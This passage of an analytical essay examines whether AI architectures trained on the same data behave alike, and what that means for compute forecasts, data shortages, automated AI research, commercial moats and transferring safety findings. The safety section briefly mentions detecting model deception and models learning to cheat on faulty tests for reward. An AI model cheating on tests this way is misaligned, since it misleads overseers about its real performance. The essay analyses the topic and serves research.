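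We could define the data as the problems and the program that checks the answers, since researchers can hold these fixed. "Same data" would then have a clear meaning, but the data wouldn't include the solutions that the model learns from. If we instead counted every attempt the model makes as data, two architectures would almost never have the same data, and it would be nearly impossible to test the claim that architectures with the same data behave alike.

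According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from reinforcement learning and other training after the base model was complete. If that is right, comparing pretraining text and model recipes leaves out the main source of OpenAI's progress in that period.

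## Which version do arguments about AI progress need?

Most forecasts of AI progress need only the modest claim that architectures differ in efficiency by roughly constant factors. The evidence supports this claim fairly well for modern designs. Predictions about future inventions, competition between companies and safety need stronger claims, which writers often defend with evidence for weaker ones.

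### Extending the compute trend

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, and then when someone could afford that much. Nobody knows what architecture such a system would use, so the model treats better software as a factor that multiplies compute. In a February 2026 opinion piece for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho calls the result of this multiplication "effective compute". A training run of 10²⁵ operations, using software five times as efficient as a baseline, counts as 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

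Ho notes that this simple picture assumes old and new software have parallel performance curves. Applied to architectures, this is a weaker form of the equal-compute version, in which architectures share a floor and an exponent but can have different coefficients.

Moderate departures from this assumption have little effect on forecasts because the trends are so steep. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, with a factor of 3.5 from larger budgets and the rest from better software. A new architecture with a constant gain of 2 would bring any given capability forward by less than four months. Even a gain that grew as quickly as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to have grown would add only a factor of about 90 while budgets grew 100,000-fold, which would put a nine-year forecast off by just under two years.

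Uncertainty about the rate of software progress is a bigger problem. The error bars on the published estimates Ho collected run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Cotra's original median date was around 2050. Ho cites Scott Alexander's argument that this may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated software progress.

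Some of the measured progress in algorithms may come from increased scale rather than invention. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) supposes that transformers are $N$ times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and $10N$ times as efficient at the scale of 2025. A forecaster who compares models from the two years would then find a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even if nobody changed the transformer in between. MIT FutureTech, summarizing the work of Gundlach and colleagues, similarly says that the progress of successive models can look exponential relative to one baseline algorithm and be zero relative to another.

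Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, guesses that better learning algorithms have contributed less than a factor of ten since 2018. He doesn't count the transformer or a correction in 2022, when researchers found that they had been making models too large for the amount of training data. He checks his guess against nanochat, a small open training program that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to run, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from code tuned to the hardware and 8 from better data. He chose these guesses to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

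A forecaster can ignore this distinction as long as budgets keep growing at the same rate, because gains that depend on scale will continue too. It matters if that growth slows. The gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year when transformer budgets grow 3.5-fold a year, but by only about 17% when they grow 1.5-fold. A forecaster who extended the old software trend through a slowdown in spending would therefore overestimate software progress.

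The evidence is good enough for this use. Modern transformers and hybrids have similar exponents, and the small differences that Chen and colleagues found would hardly change a forecast. The assumption fails for some architectures, such as the LSTM, but companies no longer use LSTMs for large language models.

### Running out of text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that people have published the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of text usable for training, after adjusting for quality and repetition. If trends continued, language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, applies a similar concern to AI systems that help build their successors. Will DePue, in *A Stargate for Data*, argues that scaling is bound to hit data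 limits and that laboratories are on course to spend over $100 billion a year on data by 2030.

How soon a company runs out of text depends on how many tokens it uses per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. But companies often train smaller models on much more text, because small models are cheaper to run. Patel and Han estimate that this overtraining reaches up to 100 times the usual ratio. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, a run of about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations would use all 300 trillion tokens.

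A shortage of fresh text slows AI progress only if nothing else can replace fresh text. None of the three versions, as stated, implies this. The closest is a variant of the equal-compute version that fixes the amount of data instead of the amount of compute. Under that variant, every architecture would learn about as much from the same text as any other.

There is little reason to believe this variant. Merrill and colleagues' fit with fixed exponents implied that a transformer needs about 1.8 times as many tokens as a hybrid to reach the same loss. If that held at the largest scales, switching to hybrids would have the same effect as increasing the stock of text from 300 to 540 trillion tokens. It is unclear whether it would hold. Bryant and Liu (2026) point out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that researchers calibrated the usual scaling laws on single passes through plentiful data, a condition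 that a data shortage would end.

The word "data" is also ambiguous here, since it can mean new text or better curation of existing text. Patel and Han found that better data saved more compute than better models did (factors of 12.0 and 3.7). Most of their text collections are selections from the same web crawl, so the gain from data came mainly from choosing and cleaning existing text. That gain doesn't show that progress depends on a supply of new text. Patel and Han add that curation can improve a fixed stock of text only so much.

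Their result may not carry over to large models either. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that filtering helps at small compute budgets but helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. The paper is cited in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. If the finding is right, the quality of text would matter less at the frontier and the quantity would matter more. This would weaken Patel and Han's result as evidence about large models but give more reason to worry about a shortage of text.

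Companies can also pay for new data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenues of around $1 billion. Much of this money pays for experts to write questions and worked answers, and for copies of websites and other software for models to practice in. This data is additional to the 300 trillion tokens. Millidge thinks the need for so much hand-made data is a reason to expect general AI later, because it suggests that models still lack some basic ability to learn.

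Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that data bottlenecks will slow AI progress but argues that they won't stop it from accelerating. It says, for example, that if AI systems invent a successor to the transformer, they will have no text about how to use it and will have to generate their own examples, and that the same will be true of the architecture after that. Each step would then take longer than it otherwise would, but it could still be faster than the step before.

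The public stock of text may well run out soon, but the evidence doesn't establish that this will slow progress. Finding out how much of the improvement in frontier models depends on new text would require an experiment like Patel and Han's at a much larger scale, with synthetic and purchased data included.

### Whether a new architecture could cause a jump

In an essay that Freethink reprinted as *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, Jack Morris argues that four breakthroughs explain AI's progress since 2012, and that each opened up a new source of data. Image classifiers learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, and transformers learned from the web. Chatbots learned from human ratings, and reasoning models learned from programs that check answers. He predicts that the next breakthrough will also come from new data, perhaps from video or robots, rather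 than from "a fancy new type of neural net".

Morris's main evidence about architecture is one comparison, in which researchers spent about a year adjusting a state-space model in hundreds of ways until it performed about as well as BERT when trained on the same data. He infers that there may be an "upper bound" on what any model can learn from a dataset, and that no change to the model will get around it.

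Here he moves between versions of the claim. The finding that two architectures performed about equally well is evidence for the equal-loss or equal-compute version, but only for those two architectures. The claim that there is an upper bound on what a network can learn from a dataset is part of the limit version. The prediction that no new architecture will bring a breakthrough requires the equal-compute version to hold even for architectures that nobody has invented yet.

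Neither step follows. Two models can have the same loss when both are well above the floor, and BERT was far from the best model that could be trained on its data. The way the researchers worked also favored a tie. If they keep adjusting a new design until it matches the old one and then stop, the two will come out equal whether or not a bound exists.

Even a large survey of existing architectures couldn't support the prediction. Suppose researchers tested 30 designs, chosen at random from all the designs people might think of, and none was a breakthrough. The proportion of breakthroughs could still be nearly 10%, since at 9.5% a sample of 30 would contain none about 5% of the time ($0.905^{30}\approx0.05$). If the proportion were only 1%, the next hundred designs would still have a 63% chance of including at least one. Real surveys are less informative because researchers test designs that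 resemble ones they already know.

Similar evidence could have misled someone in 2017. That year, Hestness and colleagues found almost identical exponents for LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, which seemed to suggest that architecture affects only the height of the curve in language modeling. The transformer appeared the same year and, on the fits of Gundlach and colleagues, had a steeper curve than the LSTM.

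Morris suggests that without transformers, the field might have settled for LSTMs or state-space models and learned from the same web text. With enough compute that may be right, but on the budgets companies had, LSTMs would probably have learned much less from it. This fits his own list, where he credits transformers with opening up the web as a source of data. He also expects Google to train on YouTube once models are efficient enough. If better architectures make new data usable, breakthroughs in data aren't independent of breakthroughs in architecture.

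A late discovery could even cause a larger jump than an early one. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody invented the transformer until 2026. With 2026 budgets, even a badly built transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so the change would be obvious immediately. The same would hold for any undiscovered architecture whose advantage grows with scale.

Byrnes expects a jump for a different reason. He thinks researchers working within one approach quickly come close to the best efficiency it allows, and he counts the small gains since the transformer as weak evidence for this. He also expects a new approach to eventually replace large language models, one that relies much less on training data and needs very little compute. Progress could then be sudden, because researchers would quickly get the new approach working well. So a very large jump is compatible with the observation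 that changes to the transformer make little difference, which people often cite as evidence against jumps.

Critics have questioned whether those gains were so small. One reader of Byrnes's post listed many techniques in recent models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested. The reader added that Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, matched two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books, so data might explain the difference. One of the researchers behind the Gundlach study also replied that it covered developments only up to mid-2023.

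Architecture has produced one very large improvement in language modeling in about a decade, so another is unlikely in any particular year. But one event is too few to estimate a reliable rate, and the record doesn't support the claim that another can't happen.

### Automated research with a fixed amount of compute

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development might produce far more advanced ones within months, even with a fixed amount of compute. This would happen through a feedback loop in which better software makes AI researchers more numerous or more capable, and they then improve the software further.

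The usual model of this loop has one main parameter. Let $R$ be all the research effort so far and $S$ the efficiency of the software, and suppose that $S$ grows as $R^r$. When AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, the effort they supply per month is proportional to $S$, so

$$\frac{dR}{dt}\;\propto\;R^{\,r}$$

Each doubling of $R$ then takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the last. If $r$ is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time, and in the model progress accelerates without limit. If $r$ is 0.65, each takes 27% longer, and the feedback loop gradually weakens.

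Researchers estimate $r$ by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort, and existing estimates lie on both sides of 1. If the gains from architecture are the same at every scale, the measured improvement in software came from research and would have happened even with fixed budgets. If those gains grow with scale, some of the measured improvement came from larger budgets, and the estimates of $r$ are too high.

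Forethought uses the results of Gundlach and colleagues to show how large this effect could be. Their extrapolation gives a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 with compute budgets as they actually grew, or a doubling about every 7 months. With budgets fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain is only 155-fold, or a doubling about every 13 months. An estimate of 1.2 for $r$ would therefore fall to about 0.65, which would turn an accelerating loop into a slowing one. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, so progress at fixed compute since then would have been much slower still.

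Another correction would raise $r$. Ho notes that many estimates assume software improves by a factor of 3 a year, while he now thinks the factor is closer to 10. By the definition above, this would slightly more than double $r$, since $\ln 10/\ln 3\approx2.1$. The two corrections are about the same size, and neither is well established. Overall, Ho considers a software explosion less likely than he did before he examined the evidence, but he doesn't rule it out.

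Scale matters for other techniques too. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models have a constant gain of 2 over dense ones, but Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, which grow with compute. One found a gain of about 7 at 10²² operations, and the other found about 20 at 10²⁰. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers works much better in large models, because a small model rarely produces a correct answer to learn from. No one has measured how the gain from this technique changes with compute.

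Forethought points out that the same evidence could also make a software explosion more likely, depending on how many useful ideas remain to be found at large scales. If some algorithms become useful only above a certain scale, past progress at smaller scales is a poor guide to what automated researchers would find at a much larger one. They would start at the largest scale anyone had reached by then, where many such algorithms might still be undiscovered.

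Ho points out that the limit on training compute may apply less to progress from better data, because AI systems might build better practice problems without larger training runs. Similarly, Patel and Han report that Ryan Greenblatt thinks many past improvements in training text are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. On this view, the claim that data matter more than architecture supports a software explosion, although people usually argue against one by claiming that fresh data are running out.

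Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough note, concluded that fixed compute might well not prevent an explosion. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill call the debate's data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize". The results on architecture support this, because the estimates above extrapolate from small LSTMs to roughly a million times as much compute.

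The question also affects policy. Forethought discusses a proposed treaty that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations. Its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a run at the limit would match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations with the original software, so the treaty would need to restrict research as well. If efficiency at fixed compute doubled only every 13 months, the figure would be about 2.5 × 10²⁵, and the limit alone would restrain capabilities more effectively.

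### The model as its dataset

Betker's post ends by identifying ChatGPT and Claude with their datasets. *The Salience of Data*, an article in the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, quotes the post to argue that data are the most plausible source of a lasting business advantage, assuming the leading laboratories have similar access to compute and talent. According to the article, a company without exclusive data could only produce a "mathematically perfect approximation of a commodity dataset".

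Betker made the limit version of the claim, which is about models with "enough weights and training time". Customers buy finite models, so the newsletter's argument depends on the equal-loss version being true for the tasks that customers pay for. It also depends on rivals being able to reach the same loss at a similar cost. A company whose architecture has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5 can train an equally good model with a third less compute, which is a commercial advantage even if customers can't tell its model from a rival's.

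The newsletter also reverses Betker's claim. Betker says that the same data lead to the same behavior, which doesn't imply that different data lead to different behavior, let alone to a product that rivals can't match. The face experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues is a counterexample, since two networks trained on entirely separate photographs produced almost the same faces. If a rival can find other data of the same kind, exclusive data may give a company no lasting advantage.

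There is good evidence that data can make a large commercial difference. Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. Qwen3 does vastly better, although he considers its architecture and training setup practically identical to Llama 2's. He attributes the improvement to a larger dataset with much more material that resembles the tests, such as synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He suspects Llama 2 knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008. But comparing two models with nearly the same architecture can't show how much changing the architecture would have mattered.

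The equal-loss version holds up fairly well for short questions, at least in small models, but many valuable uses are not like short questions. A programming assistant, for example, may have to find one definition in a long collection of files and keep track of repeated changes to it. Transformers and purely recurrent models differ on these kinds of operation. Competing models are likely to be more alike if they are all transformers or well-designed hybrids. But later reinforcement learning may still leave two companies with quite different training data, even if they start with the same text and problems.

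The claim that rivals with the same data get the same product is therefore plausible only if they also have similar architectures, budgets and later training. With all of those fixed, little besides data could make the products differ.

### Carrying safety findings across architectures

Suppose researchers find that a certain training method makes transformers reliably refuse dangerous requests, or that they can detect deception from a transformer's internal activity. They can assume the same is true of a hybrid trained on the same data only if the two models behave alike in the situations where safety matters, many of which are rare or absent in the training data. That assumption requires the strongest form of the claim, the equal-loss version on unfamiliar inputs.

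Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes some researchers' argument that AI models may be converging on a single "Platonic" way to represent the world as they become more powerful. This may be happening even when some models learn from pictures and others from text. If that were right, a method for reading one model's internal activity might work on another.

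But a shared representation of the world wouldn't be enough, because two models could represent a request to make a weapon in the same way and one could still refuse while the other complied. The models would also have to be similar on unusual inputs, where researchers have the least evidence. And some methods depend on particular components. For example, a tool that examines which earlier words a transformer attends to can't be used on a purely recurrent model, which has no attention mechanism.

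Equal loss gives very little assurance here, because loss is an average, and a model with a low average can still make large errors in rare contexts. Suppose testers send three million prompts to a transformer and get no dangerous answers. If the prompts are a fair sample of what users will send, the testers can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a million leads to a dangerous answer. A hybrid with the same loss could still give dangerous answers far more often, and the testers would have to test it to find out.

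Differences in architecture may not be the main obstacle to applying findings about one model to another, because findings don't always carry over even between two runs of the same architecture. McCoy, Min and Linzen's copies of BERT differed so much on unfamiliar sentence pairs that a safety finding from one copy would have been unreliable for the others.

Some findings should transfer between architectures better than others. If a model can earn reward by cheating on a faulty test, training reinforces the cheat in any architecture that can find it, so evidence that transformers learn to cheat is a good reason to expect the same of hybrids. Evidence that a transformer does not do something is a much weaker guide to other architectures, because they might reach a solution that the transformer never found.

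In discussing reinforcement learning, Forethought says it knows of no clear public method for measuring how well models generalize beyond their training distribution. Without one, researchers can't say in general how differently two architectures behave on unfamiliar inputs. They can only repeat particular safety tests on each new model, with several training runs where possible.

### The six arguments compared

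| Argument | Version needed | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters can extend compute trends without knowing future architectures | Equal-compute version, weakened to similar exponents and bounded efficiency factors | Fairly good for transformers and hybrids; LSTMs are an exception. The rate of software progress is a larger uncertainty |
| Progress will slow when fresh text runs out | A variant of the equal-compute version with data fixed, plus evidence that new text drives most gains at the frontier | Weak. The main experiment is small and mostly measures better selection of existing text |
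| No new architecture can cause a jump | Equal-compute version for architectures not yet invented | Out of reach of any survey of existing designs; the transformer's advantage over the LSTM counts against it |
| Automated research could speed up progress greatly at fixed compute | Depends on whether the weakened equal-compute version holds, so that gains don't grow with scale | Unsettled. The LSTM results suggest growing gains, but from very small models, and the implications go both ways |
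| Rivals with the same data get the same product | Equal-loss version on customers' tasks, plus similar training costs | Fairly good for short questions and small models; poor for long texts and for models that learn from their own attempts |
| Safety findings carry over between architectures | Equal-loss version on unfamiliar inputs | Poor. Even runs of a single architecture can differ widely |
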